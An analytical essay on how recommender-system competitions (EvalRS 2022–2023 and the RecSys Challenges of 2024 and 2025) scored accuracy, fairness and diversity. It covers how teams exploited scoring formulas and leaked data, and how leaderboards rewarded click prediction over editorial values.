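Ten rows are the minimum needed to fit nine measures and a constant, but the results agree closely with the category scores from Du and colleagues. Hit rate had the highest nominal weight in the table but almost no effect on the ranking. The two reference scores were about 0.25 apart on hit rate but only about 0.0003 apart on artist popularity, so a tiny improvement on artist popularity raised the combined score a great deal.

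### What Park's team built and gave up

Chia and colleagues call Park's team the winner, although its score of 1.55 ranked second on the published leaderboard, behind an unnamed team with 1.70. Park and colleagues reproduced the organizers' calculation before the second phase and found "an enormous gap" between the weights of artist popularity and hit rate, so they concentrated on artist popularity.

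Their main tool was a variational autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress its input into a short code and reconstruct the input from that code. The usual version takes a user's list of songs, but theirs took a song's list of listeners and, in reconstructing it, estimated who else might play the song. The team found that this version was more likely to recommend obscure songs.

For the second phase, the team divided the songs into four groups by artist popularity and trained a separate network on each. They also added a penalty for reconstructing some groups of songs less accurately than others. Every user's list had the same quotas of 38 songs from the least popular artists, 20 from each of the other three groups, and one from the least-played tracks. The remaining song came from a different model, a form of matrix factorization that did well on the "being less wrong" test. Since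 that test considered only the first recommendation, the team put this song at the top.

Park and colleagues' first-phase model was much more accurate than their final entry. It found the hidden song for 21 percent of users, compared with 1.6 percent for the final entry and 3.6 percent for the baseline. Under the first phase's plain average, the earlier model would have scored 0.0138 and the final entry 0.0083. The second-phase formula would have given the earlier model about −9, far below the baseline's −1.21.

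The final entry had much smaller gaps between groups, but its low hit rate alone accounts for a large part of that improvement. Replacing the first-phase model's lists for a random 92 percent of users with songs they would never play would have lowered its hit rate to about the final entry's level and shrunk every gap in proportion.

| Measure | First-phase model | Same model with 92% of lists spoiled | Final entry |
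|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.212 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| MRED, artist popularity | −0.0216 | −0.0016 | −0.0010 |
| MRED, track popularity | −0.0529 | −0.0040 | −0.0023 |
| MRED, country | −0.0248 | −0.0019 | −0.0037 |
| MRED, user activity | −0.0287 | −0.0022 | −0.0029 |
| MRED, gender | −0.0144 | −0.0011 | −0.0007 |

The spoiled model's gaps would be somewhat larger in practice, because chance differences between small groups shrink more slowly than the hit rate. Even so, spoiling the model would have achieved most of what the quotas and separate networks did. The team's design did help with the two popularity measures, which were the ones the team targeted.

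Park and colleagues recognized that MRED doesn't account for a system's overall hit rate. It treats an average gap of 0.01 between groups as equally fair whether the hit rate is 0.2 or 0.02, although the gap is small in the first case and large in the second. They proposed dividing the spread of the groups' hit rates by the overall hit rate. By their calculation, the final entry was fairer than the first-phase model across tracks of different popularity (0.07 against 0.26, where lower is fairer) but less fair across artists. Dividing the published MRED scores by the hit rates gives the opposite result for artists, so the evidence there is mixed.

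The fourth-placed entry, by Du and colleagues, made a similar trade-off. It adapted a method for learning word meanings from sentences, treating each listening history as a sentence and each song as a word, and it combined models for different groups of users. Compared with the baseline, it gained about 2.5 points from the fairness category and lost about 0.1 from the other two combined.

### A minimum hit rate and the entries just above it

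The organizers anticipated a recommender that always misses, so they set a minimum hit rate. According to a footnote in Giobergia's paper, any entry below 0.015 received a score of −100. This rule, one of the remedies that Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory suggests, kept useless entries off the top of the leaderboard but gave teams little reason to exceed the minimum.

| Place | Score | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
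| 1 | 1.70 | 0.0155 |
| 2 (Park and colleagues) | 1.55 | 0.0161 |
| 3 (Giobergia) | 1.33 | 0.0156 |
| 4 (Du and colleagues) | 1.18 | 0.0216 |
| 5 | 1.14 | 0.0188 |
| 6 | 1.03 | 0.0150 |
| 7 | 0.75 | 0.0179 |
| 8 | 0.43 | 0.0182 |
| 9 | −1.15 | 0.0324 |
| Baseline | −1.21 | 0.0363 |

All nine teams had a lower hit rate than the baseline. The sixth-placed team's hit rate was 0.015006, which exceeded the minimum by less than one user in 100,000. The median across all submissions was 0.0175, which the organizers saw as a sign of unintended "gaming" of the leaderboard.

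The formula explains why entries crowded just above the minimum hit rate. A team with a hit rate of 0.03 could halve it and lose less than a hundredth of a point, and if the misses were spread evenly, its gaps would halve too. Raising the minimum would have produced more accurate entries, but teams would still have had a reason to stop just above it.

Having a hit rate so close to the minimum was also risky. Giobergia's entry learned to place similar users near each other, similar songs near each other, and users near the songs they liked. When Giobergia removed the part that compared users with users, the recommender became slightly worse, but its hit rate fell below the minimum of 0.015, so its score dropped from 1.33 to −100.

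### Pareto dominance and the 14-fold estimate

Even when measures conflict, two systems can sometimes be ranked without choosing weights. A system Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. If each system is better on at least one measure, neither dominates, and choosing between them requires judging which measures matter more. The systems that no other system dominates form the Pareto front.

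*Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance* (2026) has a good example, also using Last.fm data. One method of reordering a recommender's lists raised an index of fairness between items from 0.042 to 0.101 and lowered the hit rate from 0.765 to 0.742. Another raised the index only to 0.094 and lowered the hit rate to 0.581, so the first method did better on both measures. But the second method scored higher on a different fairness measure, based on entropy (0.735 against 0.727), so neither method dominates the other when all three measures are used.

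Adding measures therefore tends to increase the number of systems that nobody can rank without further assumptions. A leaderboard has to rank them anyway, and its formula implicitly sets an exchange rate between the measures, which is how much gain on one offsets a given loss on another. In their 2023 re-analysis, Chia and colleagues compared the exchange rate in their contest with the one they found among the best entries.

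They kept the entries that no other entry dominated on hit rate and MRED for user activity, and fitted a straight line through them. Along this line, each 0.001 improvement in MRED went with a loss of about 0.0079 in hit rate, a ratio of 7.9 to 1. The contest's rescaling, which used only the baseline and the best first-phase entry, implied a ratio of 44.4 to 1. That entry had beaten the baseline on both measures, so comparing the two could not show how much accuracy is lost when fairness improves.

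Chia and colleagues conclude that the contest in effect gave this fairness measure 14 times the importance of hit rate, "much more than we had intended". The two ratios alone give only 44.4 / 7.9, or about 5.6. A figure of 14 would require the fairness measure's nominal weight to be 2.5 times that of hit rate, and the paper does not give the weights it used. With the nominal weights inferred from the fourth-placed entry's scores, 0.075 for the fairness measure and 0.125 for hit rate, the figure is 5.6 × 0.6, or about 3.4.

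The 14 is therefore best read as a rough estimate. Chia and colleagues say that the two scoring methods do not allow an exact comparison, and the slope of the line depends on which entries were on the front. In every version of the calculation, fairness counted for more than the organizers intended. User activity was the fairness measure with the smallest effect per unit. An equal improvement in artist popularity added about 19 times as many points, but nobody has published the trade-off line needed to express that as a multiple of hit rate's importance.

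### Converting every measure into hit rate

The organizers proposed a new formula that uses the fitted line directly. For hit rate and one other measure, it is

score = (1 − w) × hit rate − w × expected hit rate,

where w is the importance of the other measure, from 0 to 1. The expected hit rate is the point on the line that corresponds to the entry's score on that measure. With several measures, the formula adds up one such term for each.

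Suppose the line is expected hit rate = 0.01 − 8 × MRED, and w is 0.5. An entry with an MRED of −0.020 has an expected hit rate of 0.17, and one with an MRED of −0.005 has an expected hit rate of 0.05. If both entries achieve exactly their expected hit rates, both score zero. If the second entry instead achieves a hit rate of 0.10, it scores 0.5 × 0.10 − 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025.

This is an improvement because the exchange rate comes from many entries, so it depends less on which two reference systems happened to be chosen. The organizers also put the measures in the same units and then set the importance of each one separately.

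But the formula still allows the degenerate solution. In the example, a recommender that always misses has an MRED of zero, an expected hit rate of 0.01 and a score of −0.005, almost the same as the score of an entry that finds the song for 17 percent of users. Only another entry with perfect equality could dominate this recommender, so it would normally be on the Pareto front and help determine the line. When Chia and colleagues applied the new formula to the 2022 entries, many that had fallen below the minimum hit rate ranked high, so a contest using this formula would still need a minimum.

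When the trade-off is a straight line, the importance setting w also favors one end of the line or the other unless it is exactly 0.5. For any entry on the line, the actual and expected hit rates are equal, so its score is (1 − 2w) × hit rate. All of these entries tie at w = 0.5, the most accurate wins at 0.4, and the least accurate wins at 0.6. Organizers who wanted fairness to count somewhat more than accuracy would therefore reward the entry that misses most often. A curved trade-off could favor a compromise, but then a straight line would misjudge entries wherever the curve departs from it. Chia and colleagues list the assumption of linearity among the method's limitations.

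Another limitation they acknowledge is that the formula compares each measure only with hit rate. If three systems were scored from 0 to 10 on accuracy, fairness and diversity, an all-rounder might get 5, 5 and 5, and two specialists 6, 6, 0 and 6, 0, 6. The first specialist beats the all-rounder on both accuracy and fairness, and the second beats it on both accuracy and diversity, so the all-rounder would not help determine either line, even though neither specialist beats it on all three measures. Comparing measures in pairs keeps the data manageable but may undervalue the balanced systems that the challenge was meant to encourage.

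The organizers suggest updating the lines as new entries arrive, which they expect to make gaming harder. Updating would also make a team's score depend on what its rivals submit. The lines reflect only systems that people have built, so they may overstate how much accuracy a system must lose to be fairer.

### The 2023 edition

The following year, the organizers planned a half-day hackathon on evaluation itself instead of ranking entrants by the new formula. In *EvalRS 2023. Well-Rounded Recommender Systems For Real-World Deployments*, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2023) describe an August event where participants could propose a new metric, analyze a model or measure a trade-off, such as the one between privacy and accuracy. The organizers provided data and code, and planned cash prizes in several categories. They deliberately kept the criteria open but leaned toward clever ideas with real-world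 impact.

They also gave participants more information about 361,218 of the songs, such as predicted emotions, listeners' tags and numerical summaries of the lyrics. This allowed tests that the 2022 data could not support, such as checking whether a wrong recommendation at least matched the mood of the hidden song.

The organizers of the 2022 challenge had already asked entrants to propose their own test, and Giobergia won the prize for the best one. The winning test checks whether people who listen to many different artists get more varied recommendations than people who keep to a few. A random recommender scores about zero on it, and Giobergia's own system scored 0.25 out of a possible 1.

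With open criteria, no formula tells participants which quality to sacrifice, but the organizers had to judge the contributions themselves.

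## The RecSys Challenge 2024: editorial values announced, clicks scored

The organizers of EvalRS put accuracy, fairness and variety into one score. Two years later, the organizers of a larger contest, the RecSys Challenge 2024, measured the variety of the entries but left it out of the ranking. The RecSys Challenge is the yearly competition of the leading academic conference on recommender systems, usually with data from a company. The 2024 data came from Ekstra Bladet, a Danish tabloid. In the official announcement, ACM RecSys' *RecSys Challenge 2024*, the organizers promised to address the "normative complexities" of recommending news, including whether recommenders "resonate with editorial values", but they ranked the teams by how well they predicted clicks.

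### Ordering articles that readers had already seen

*EB-NeRD* (Kruse, Lindskow and colleagues, 2024) describes the data, which cover about 38 million page visits by 1.1 million readers over six weeks in the spring of 2023. Each record lists the articles that appeared on a reader's screen during one visit, in shuffled order, and the ones the reader clicked. Entrants also received the text of 125,000 articles, the readers' earlier clicks, the time and device of each visit, and for some readers age and gender. The organizers hid the clicks for the last week, and entrants had to rank the articles in each of that week's visits by how likely the reader was to click them.

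The headline metric was AUC, which the organizers multiplied by 100, so a random order scores about 50.

A typical list had only about eleven articles, and the newspaper's site had already shown the reader all of them, so entrants had no influence over which stories people saw. To see what the systems would do with a wider choice, the organizers added 200,000 artificial visits in which every reader's list held the same 250 newly published articles. They calculated four beyond-accuracy metrics on these visits and counted the recommended articles by category, topic and sentiment, but none of the results affected a team's rank.

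### Diversity, serendipity, novelty and coverage

The four metrics came from information retrieval research, and the organizers applied them to news. Two of them use a distance between articles, calculated from numerical representations of the articles.

| Measure | Calculation | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity | Average distance between pairs of articles in a reader's list | Articles unlike one another |
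| Serendipity | Average distance between the recommended articles and those the reader clicked before | Articles unlike the reader's past choices |
| Novelty | Average of −log₂ p, where p is an article's popularity on a scale from 0 to 1 | Articles that few people read |
| Coverage | Share of the available articles that appear in at least one reader's list | Different lists for different readers |

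Each additional point on the novelty scale means an article is half as popular. An article with a popularity of one in eight scores 3, and one with a popularity of one in 2,048 scores 11.

The formulas measure less than the metrics' names suggest. Serendipity usually means a lucky find, but its formula measures only how unfamiliar an article is, not whether the reader is glad to find it. Coverage counts every article recommended to at least one reader. If each list had five articles, a system could reach full coverage by dividing the 250 articles among 50 readers and giving the other 199,950 readers the same list.

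### Nearly equal AUC, different news

The winning team, called ":D", and the runner-up, BlackPearl, were about one AUC point apart. Given a hundred random pairs of a clicked and an unclicked article, the winner would rank about one more pair correctly. The two teams' recommendations from the 250 articles had little in common.

| | :D | BlackPearl | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 89.24 | 88.15 | 49.98 |
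| Share of recommendations in the news category | 42% | 4% | 16% |
| Share in entertainment | 4.5% | 36% | 8.4% |

The last column, a random order, serves as a reference because it reproduces the mix of articles on offer. The winner recommended more than two and a half times as much news as the random order did, and the runner-up a quarter as much. The pattern was reversed for entertainment. The two systems scored almost the same on the contest's metric, although an editor would regard their selections as two different newspapers.

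AUC leaves this much freedom because it depends only on how clicked articles rank against unclicked ones. Suppose a reader clicks one article out of eleven. The AUC for that visit is the share of the other ten that rank below the clicked one. If the clicked article comes first, the AUC is perfect in any of the 3,628,800 possible orders of the other ten, so the next four places could all go to politics or all to celebrities without changing the score.

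The separate models inside each team's entry make it unlikely that the gap between the two teams reflects a difference in what they were trying to do. Both teams, like the Netflix Prize winners, blended several models, and Kruse and colleagues tested the main ones individually. The winner's three were a Transformer (a neural network that considers all the articles in a list together) and two decision-tree models, LightGBM and CatBoost. BlackPearl used two versions of CatBoost and a neural network called HUIM.

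| Model | AUC | News | Sports | Entertainment | Auto-generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| :D, Transformer | 88.64 | 13.0% | 31.0% | 16.6% | 0.7% |
| :D, LightGBM | 88.17 | 40.3% | 26.1% | 7.2% | 4.3% |
| :D, CatBoost | 88.05 | 45.7% | 13.1% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| BlackPearl, CatBoost (query-level) | 87.89 | 9.1% | 2.0% | 30.1% | 1.9% |
| BlackPearl, CatBoost (pairwise) | 87.54 | 15.2% | 1.4% | 8.5% | 36.6% |
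| BlackPearl, HUIM | 87.29 | 0.6% | 31.9% | 16.3% | 33.0% |
| Random order | 49.98 | 16.0% | 16.8% | 8.4% | 38.0% |

The same three people built the winning team's Transformer and CatBoost models with the same goal, and the models' AUCs differ by 0.6 points. News made up 13 percent of one model's recommendations and 46 percent of the other's. The choice of algorithm was enough to produce this difference, whether or not anyone on the team preferred either mix.

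The systems also recommended different news to women and men. On average across the 32 best teams, the share of sports in recommendations was 6.3 percentage points lower for women than for men, and the share of entertainment was 2.6 points higher. With the winner's Transformer, the share of crime news was 7.1 points higher for women. These figures are based on only 5,030 women, compared with 28,404 men, but such gaps could grow or vanish without any visible effect on the leaderboard.

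The artificial test limits how far these results apply to a working newspaper. Teams had built their systems to rank about eleven articles that readers were already seeing, but the organizers applied them to 250 that no reader had seen. A system that behaves strangely on such a list might behave normally on a real one. Kruse and colleagues also ran each method only once, so some of the differences between methods may be due to chance. Even with these limits, a newspaper that picked a system from the top of this leaderboard could not have told from its AUC which mix of news it was getting.

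### Leaked information about the future

In *Enhancing News Recommendation with Transformers and Ensemble Learning*, Fujikawa, Murakami and Sugawara (2025) of DeNA, a Japanese internet company, explain how their team won. They also report in their slides that the data contained information a recommender would not have when making a prediction, a flaw that affected the whole contest.

In the article files, the organizers included how many times each article appeared on readers' screens and how many clicks it received during its first seven days. If an article was only a few hours old when a reader visited, almost all of those clicks had yet to happen. Dividing clicks by appearances gives the article's eventual click rate, which is a large part of what entrants were supposed to predict.

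The lists of articles shown in the test week leaked more information. Entrants did not know which articles readers had clicked, but they could see which ones had appeared on each reader's screen and when. An article that appears on thousands of screens within five minutes is probably a big story. The winners counted appearances before and after each visit. Entrants in the Netflix Prize had also gained from knowing which films people went on to rate.

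Counting an article's appearances before the visit is a borderline case of leakage. A newspaper could do it, but only with a system that processes its traffic within minutes. Fujikawa and colleagues doubted that the organizers had meant entrants to use these counts, so they treated them as a leak. They then removed information from their Transformer step by step.

| What the Transformer could use | AUC, validation week | AUC, test week |
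|---|---|---|
| Everything | 87.34 | 88.64 |
| Nothing from after the visit | 84.95 | 86.80 |
| No appearances from the week being predicted | 74.83 | 76.99 |

The drop from 88.64 to 76.99 looks severe because it puts the winning team's best model below the reduced scores that rivals reported. *Exploiting Contextual Normalizations and Article Endorsement for News Recommendation* (Alari, Campana and colleagues, 2024) describes the entry of the best academic team, which finished sixth. Without leaked information, that team's eight individual models averaged 79.0, down from 81.1.

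But the teams removed different things. Alari and colleagues removed only information about the future and kept their most useful signal, a count of how often an article had appeared in the preceding hours. The comparable figure for the winner is in the middle row. On the validation week, which both teams used, the winner's Transformer fell by 2.4 points to 84.95, and Alari and colleagues' models fell by 2.1 points on average. The winner stays ahead, but the comparison is rough because Alari and colleagues trained these models on a small sample of the data. No one has published the whole leaderboard with the leaks removed, so we can't tell how many places would have changed.

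In *JSAI2025 RecSysChallenge2024 優勝報告*, a talk in Japanese about the victory, Naoki Murakami (2025) recalls that several entrants, including the winners, reported the problem during the contest. The organizers let everyone use the leaked information. It was spread so widely through the data that they could hardly have checked who was using it, and a ban would have favored teams that broke the rule. In return, teams that submitted papers afterwards had to report their scores without it.

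The ablation also helps explain why the mix of news was so different. Information from after the visit added 1.8 points to the AUC of the winner's Transformer, while articles' appearances before the visit added almost ten. Most of the difference in AUC between strong and weak entries therefore came from knowing what was popular in the last few minutes, which depends little on what an article is about. Fujikawa and colleagues concentrated on features that were "less influenced by article content", such as the time since publication, because an article's popularity fades so fast. In one of the academic team's models, the highest-ranked measure of whether an article's topics matched the reader's history came thirteenth in importance. The team had started with 392 features and dropped 136 that did too little to improve AUC.

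By contrast, NRMS, a neural network designed for news that uses readers' click histories and the articles themselves, reached an AUC of only 61.0. Ranking articles by their number of clicks gave 59.7. Entrants therefore had good reason to ignore the content of the news. On the 250 articles that nobody had seen, recent appearances were of little use to a system, so any weak preferences it had learned for subjects or publication times could affect the result more. This is an inference from how the systems worked, and nobody has tested it directly.

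### A diversity-first entry that matched a random order

One team took the announced editorial values seriously and entered a system designed for variety. In *Recommendations for the Recommenders*, Heitz, Inel and Vrijenhoek (2024) describe how it performed and what they think was wrong with the contest.

Their method is a random walk on a network that links readers to the articles they have clicked. The walk goes from one reader to an article they clicked, then to another reader of that article, and then to another article that the second reader clicked. The articles it reaches most often are those that similar readers like. To keep popular articles from dominating, the method divides the probability of reaching each article by the square of its number of clicks. Suppose the walk reaches an article with 100 clicks with a probability of 0.05, and one with 5 clicks with a probability of 0.001.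 Their scores are 0.05/10,000 = 0.000005 and 0.001/25 = 0.00004, so the article with 5 clicks ranks first, with a score eight times as high.

A walk can only reach articles that somebody has already clicked. When it found no path from a reader to the articles on the list, the system put the newest ones first. The result was an AUC of 50.05, which Heitz and colleagues admit is close to guessing. They attribute it to the short lists, which left their method little to choose from. That can't be the whole explanation, because other teams scored in the high eighties on the same lists. News goes out of date within hours, and a method that relies on three weeks of old clicks has little data on new stories.

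Heitz and colleagues compared their entry with a baseline from the organizers and with the average of the top three teams. They concluded that the results "clearly indicate a trade-off" between accuracy on one side and diversity, novelty and serendipity on the other. The results look different when the comparison also includes the organizers' random order.

| | Diversity-first entry | Random order | Organizers' baseline | Top three, according to Heitz and colleagues |
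|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 50.05 | 49.98 | 56.84 | 76.43 |
| nDCG@5 | 0.351 | 0.349 | 0.395 | 0.612 |
| Diversity | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Serendipity | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Novelty | 11.1 | 11.1 | 3.1 | 5.8 |

The diversity-first entry scored almost the same as a random order on all five measures. This is expected on the artificial lists, where the walk could not reach articles that no reader had clicked. The comparison therefore shows what a system loses by abandoning prediction altogether, but not what a system that predicts well would lose by adding some variety. Greater diversity did not always come with lower accuracy, since the organizers' baseline was both more accurate and more diverse than the entry built for diversity.

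Heitz and colleagues report an AUC of 76.43 for the top three, but the three best teams in the organizers' final results average about 88. Heitz and colleagues took their numbers from the contest website and do not explain the difference. They may have used an earlier version of the leaderboard or different submissions. The low diversity they report for the top three may therefore not describe the teams that finished on top. In the final results, the winner had the highest diversity and coverage of the top five.

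### Whether accuracy costs variety

The individual models that Kruse and colleagues tested allow a better check of the trade-off, because they cover a wide range of AUC.

| Model | AUC | Diversity | Serendipity | Novelty | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| :D, Transformer | 88.6 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 4.3 | 0.56 |
| :D, LightGBM | 88.2 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 5.6 | 0.67 |
| :D, CatBoost | 88.1 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 3.4 | 0.48 |
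| BlackPearl, CatBoost (query-level) | 87.9 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 4.7 | 0.15 |
| BlackPearl, CatBoost (pairwise) | 87.5 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 9.6 | 0.34 |
| BlackPearl, HUIM | 87.3 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 10.1 | 0.52 |
| DIN, a neural network made for advertising | 71.5 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 5.5 | 0.62 |
| NRMS | 61.0 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 12.0 | 0.88 |
| Random order | 50.0 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 11.1 | 1.00 |

Diversity shows no sign of a trade-off with accuracy. The winner's CatBoost model beats a random order by 38 AUC points and is also more diverse, while the two weakest trained models are among the least diverse. Serendipity hardly varies. Novelty looks more likely to conflict with accuracy, since people click popular articles and a system that predicts clicks will tend to favor them. The connection is loose, though, as HUIM gave readers far more obscure articles than DIN did and was 16 points more accurate. Coverage also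 tends to be lower in the accurate models, but it ranges from 0.15 to 0.67 among systems whose AUCs are within a point of each other. At 0.15, 200,000 readers between them received only 38 of the 250 articles.

These systems all had AUC as their goal, so the table can't show how much accuracy a team would lose by deliberately pursuing variety. It does suggest that many teams could have had more variety by choosing among models that were about equally accurate. Heitz and colleagues say that the trade-off is avoidable and cite several studies that combined accuracy and diversity in news recommendation. Their argument about incentives doesn't depend on the trade-off, because a team has no reason to look for variety that earns no points, even if adding it would barely reduce accuracy.

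Ranking teams by the other measures, the simplest remedy, would not have worked. In the same table, a random order scores higher than every trained model on coverage and serendipity, and only NRMS exceeds it on novelty. In the official results, the random order also beat the top teams on novelty and coverage. It is a degenerate solution, like the recommender in EvalRS that always misses.

A high diversity score is harder to get by chance, but it may not mean what an editor would hope. The winner's CatBoost model had the highest diversity in the table, but 83 percent of its recommendations came from three categories (news, personal finance and crime). The Transformer spread its recommendations much more evenly over the newspaper's sections and scored lower. The formula compares the articles within one reader's list without taking their sections into account, so a list can score as diverse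 and still leave out sports and culture.

Putting these measures into a composite score would have created another problem, because the test data labeled the artificial visits. A team could have submitted its best click predictions for the real visits and, for the artificial ones, lists designed only for variety. It would have scored well on both without building a single system whose recommendations were accurate and varied.

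### Stated values, separate leaderboards and live tests

Heitz and colleagues address their criticism mainly to the conference and thank the organizers for a high-quality dataset. They also concede that one clear criterion makes it easier to pick a winner. But they object that the organizers mentioned editorial values in the description and then neither defined them nor rewarded entrants for serving them. Entrants were not told how Ekstra Bladet understood diversity. They also didn't know how the site had chosen the articles in each list or where on the screen each had appeared, so they couldn't tell whether readers picked a story for its subject or because it was at the top.

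Kruse and colleagues leave values out of the score because, in their view, researchers do not yet know enough about how measures such as diversity relate to outcomes that matter to society. Without that knowledge, they argue, a target would mean little. They add that some effects, such as growing differences in what readers know, only develop over repeated visits to a live site, which a fixed list of 250 articles cannot reproduce.

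This is a fair reason not to score the four generic measures, but a weaker one for not scoring a more modest goal. Heitz and colleagues cite a study of Ekstra Bladet's site during the 2022 Danish general election, in which personalized recommendations led readers to softer news and a narrower range of topics and political actors. The organizers could have asked entrants to raise AUC while keeping the mix of topics and politicians close to the newspaper's own. Checking this requires counting articles, which the organizers did anyway, and the goal reflects a value that the newspaper's editors are entitled to set.

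Heitz and colleagues recommend that organizers of future challenges define the values they care about and rank entries on several leaderboards instead of one. They would then test the best systems from each leaderboard on live users, as the RecSys Challenge did in 2017. They also want people from other disciplines to take part in ways other than submitting models. Finally, they want one person to oversee the challenge for several years, because the chairs change annually and lessons get lost.

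Separate leaderboards improve on the EvalRS formula because nobody has to decide how much diversity makes up for a lost point of accuracy. But a random order would top a leaderboard for coverage, so each leaderboard would need a minimum AUC, and the EvalRS entrants clustered just above their minimum. Live tests would address more of the problems, because the same recommendations would determine both clicks and variety, entrants couldn't use leaked information about the future, and the organizers could follow readers over several visits. Live tests are slow and expensive, though, and a newspaper takes a risk when it shows its readers the work of outsiders, which is presumably why the proposal covers only the best entries. The 2025 challenge changed the scoring formula but did not score entries on a newspaper's goals.

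The organizers Kruse, Lindskow and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Design Choices Matter in Recommender Systems*, a short commentary in Nature Machine Intelligence, that the best models had similar accuracy but markedly different results on the other measures. They call for more research on aligning recommenders with norms.

Some of them have since tried out a way of doing this on the same data. Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift*, start from a finished recommender and a target mix of categories that the newspaper chooses. The method, called NAILS, multiplies the predicted probability of a click on each article by

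target share of its category / current share of its category,

and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1 for each reader. Suppose a recommender gives 10 percent of its total probability to news, 40 percent to sports and 50 percent to everything else, and the editors want 20, 20 and 60. News articles get a factor of 2, sports articles 0.5 and the rest 1.2. A reader with probabilities of 0.2 for a news story, 0.3 for a match report and 0.5 for a recipe ends up with about 0.35, 0.13 and 0.52. The news story now ranks above the match report, but the reader's own tastes still count. A separate setting controls how much of the adjustment to apply.

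They tested two targets on NRMS. One was the mix of categories in the lists of candidate articles, which they take as an approximation of what the editors intended. The other gave every category an equal share. Moving toward the editors' mix raised AUC, both with NAILS and with CaliRec, an older method that rearranges finished lists. Moving toward equal shares generally lowered it. This suggests that the effect of serving editorial values on accuracy depends on which values the target expresses. Few editors would want equal shares, which would give opinion pieces, 3 percent of the newspaper's articles, as much room as entertainment, which makes up 23 percent.

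The gain in AUC may be partly due to the weak starting point. NRMS had an AUC of only 61 in the challenge, and a recommender that misjudges how much readers care about whole categories can benefit from almost any sensible correction. A system with an AUC of 88 has less to gain. NAILS also changed individual readers' lists only modestly when aiming for the editors' mix, whereas CaliRec came much closer to the target. The editors' mix is a proxy for what the editors wanted, derived from what the site displayed in one period rather than from their stated preferences.

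## The RecSys Challenges of 2025 and 2026: weighted scores and rank sums

In 2024 the RecSys organizers measured variety but didn't use it to rank entrants. In the next two editions variety counted toward the headline metric, but each measure of it had a weight of only a tenth. The 2025 contest, on online shopping, also had six tasks, which the organizers combined by adding up entrants' ranks. In the 2026 contest, on music, a language model graded the text that entrants' systems wrote, and its grades made up 30 percent of the score.

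### One profile for six predictions

Online shops try to predict things such as whether a customer will return and what they will buy, and often build a separate model for each prediction. Synerise, the company that ran the 2025 challenge, wanted one numerical profile per shopper that would work for every prediction. *Encode Me If You Can* (Klenitskiy, Fatkulin and colleagues, 2025) describes the data, which included 156 million page visits, 10 million searches and 1.8 million purchases. Entrants turned each of a million shoppers' histories into a list of numbers and submitted only those lists. Klenitskiy's team, which finished second, used 1,066 numbers per shopper.

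The organizers then trained their own small neural network on the profiles, once for each task, and scored its predictions for the following 14 days. Entrants knew three of the tasks in advance:

- whether a shopper would stop buying
- which of 100 popular product categories the shopper would buy from
- which of 100 popular products the shopper would buy

The organizers kept the other three targets secret until the contest was over so that teams would build generally useful profiles instead of fitting them to known targets. The secret targets were whether a shopper would buy anything, which newly popular products the shopper would buy, and which price ranges the shopper would buy in.

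In *From Sequences to Profiles*, the fifth-placed team, Colecchia, Orazio Drago and colleagues (2025), added each shopper's estimated interest in the 100 listed products to its profiles. This raised its score on the known product task from 0.8122 to 0.8130 but lowered its score on the secret task about new products from 0.8136 to 0.8005. Some of the drop may be chance, since Klenitskiy and colleagues found that small changes to the profiles moved scores on that task a lot.

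### Novelty and diversity at a tenth each

For the known category and product tasks, Synerise's *RecSys Challenge 2025* gives the formula

score = 0.8 × AUC + 0.1 × novelty + 0.1 × diversity.

Raising AUC by 0.01 adds 0.008 to this score. A team would have to raise novelty by 0.08, eight times as much on a scale of the same length, to get the same gain. Which is the better use of effort depends on how hard each improvement is, but AUC was also the main metric for the rest of the contest, so work on it helped on several tasks at once.

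The second-, fourth- and fifth-placed teams all mention that novelty and diversity counted toward these scores, but none describes a component aimed at either. Colecchia and colleagues tuned their model of product preferences on AUC alone. In *Blending Sequential Embeddings, Graphs, and Engineered Features*, the fourth-placed team, Makeev, Andreev and colleagues (2025), used the full formula to test which parts of their system helped. However, they report only the combined score, so readers can't tell a gain in diversity from a gain in accuracy.

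Teams also probably could not have done much about either measure. In EvalRS, a team could put an obscure song in a listener's list directly. In the 2025 challenge, the organizers' network, which was trained to predict purchases, picked the products from only 100 bestsellers. Teams controlled only the shopper profiles that the network took as input. Because the organizers had published the network and the scoring code, a team could have tried many versions of its profiles and kept the one with the most varied predictions, but that would have been a lot of work for a tenth of the score on two tasks.

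Novelty and diversity may still have decided some places, even if no team worked on them. The second- and third-placed teams both scored 0.8180 on the category task, and the overall winner scored 0.8179. A difference of about 0.001 in novelty would have been enough to reverse that order. The effective weight of the two measures is unknown because the published leaderboards show only combined scores.

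### Adding up places

The organizers ranked the teams separately on each task and combined the rankings with a Borda count. On each task, a team gets one point for every team ranked below it, so the team in place k of N gets N − k points. The team with the most points over all tasks wins.

| Team | Stops buying | Categories | Products | Buys anything | New products | Prices | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
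| rec2 | 0.7375 | 0.8179 | 0.8224 | 0.7717 | 0.8293 | 0.8161 | 662 |
| ai_lab_recsys (Klenitskiy) | 0.7376 | 0.8180 | 0.8130 | 0.7649 | 0.8052 | 0.8117 | 653 |
| SenseLab | 0.7374 | 0.8180 | 0.8081 | 0.7637 | 0.8081 | 0.8116 | 647 |
| ambitious (Makeev) | 0.7389 | 0.8151 | 0.8041 | 0.7699 | 0.7948 | 0.8147 | 641 |
| embednbreakfast (Colecchia) | 0.7366 | 0.8162 | 0.8134 | 0.7575 | 0.8039 | 0.8067 | 638 |

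A Borda count avoids the problem that distorted EvalRS, where rescaling gave some measures far more influence than the organizers intended. Ranks have the same scale on every task, so nobody has to decide how much a point of AUC on one task is worth on another. But the size of a lead no longer matters. rec2 was 0.021 ahead of the next-best team in the table on new products, and 0.0001 behind ai_lab_recsys on predicting who would stop buying. If no other team came in between, each of these gaps was worth one point. Ignoring the size of a lead limits how much a team can gain from a lucky result on an unstable task, but tiny differences can lose a team several points where many teams are close together.

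For these five teams the choice of method made no difference, since adding up their raw scores gives the same order.

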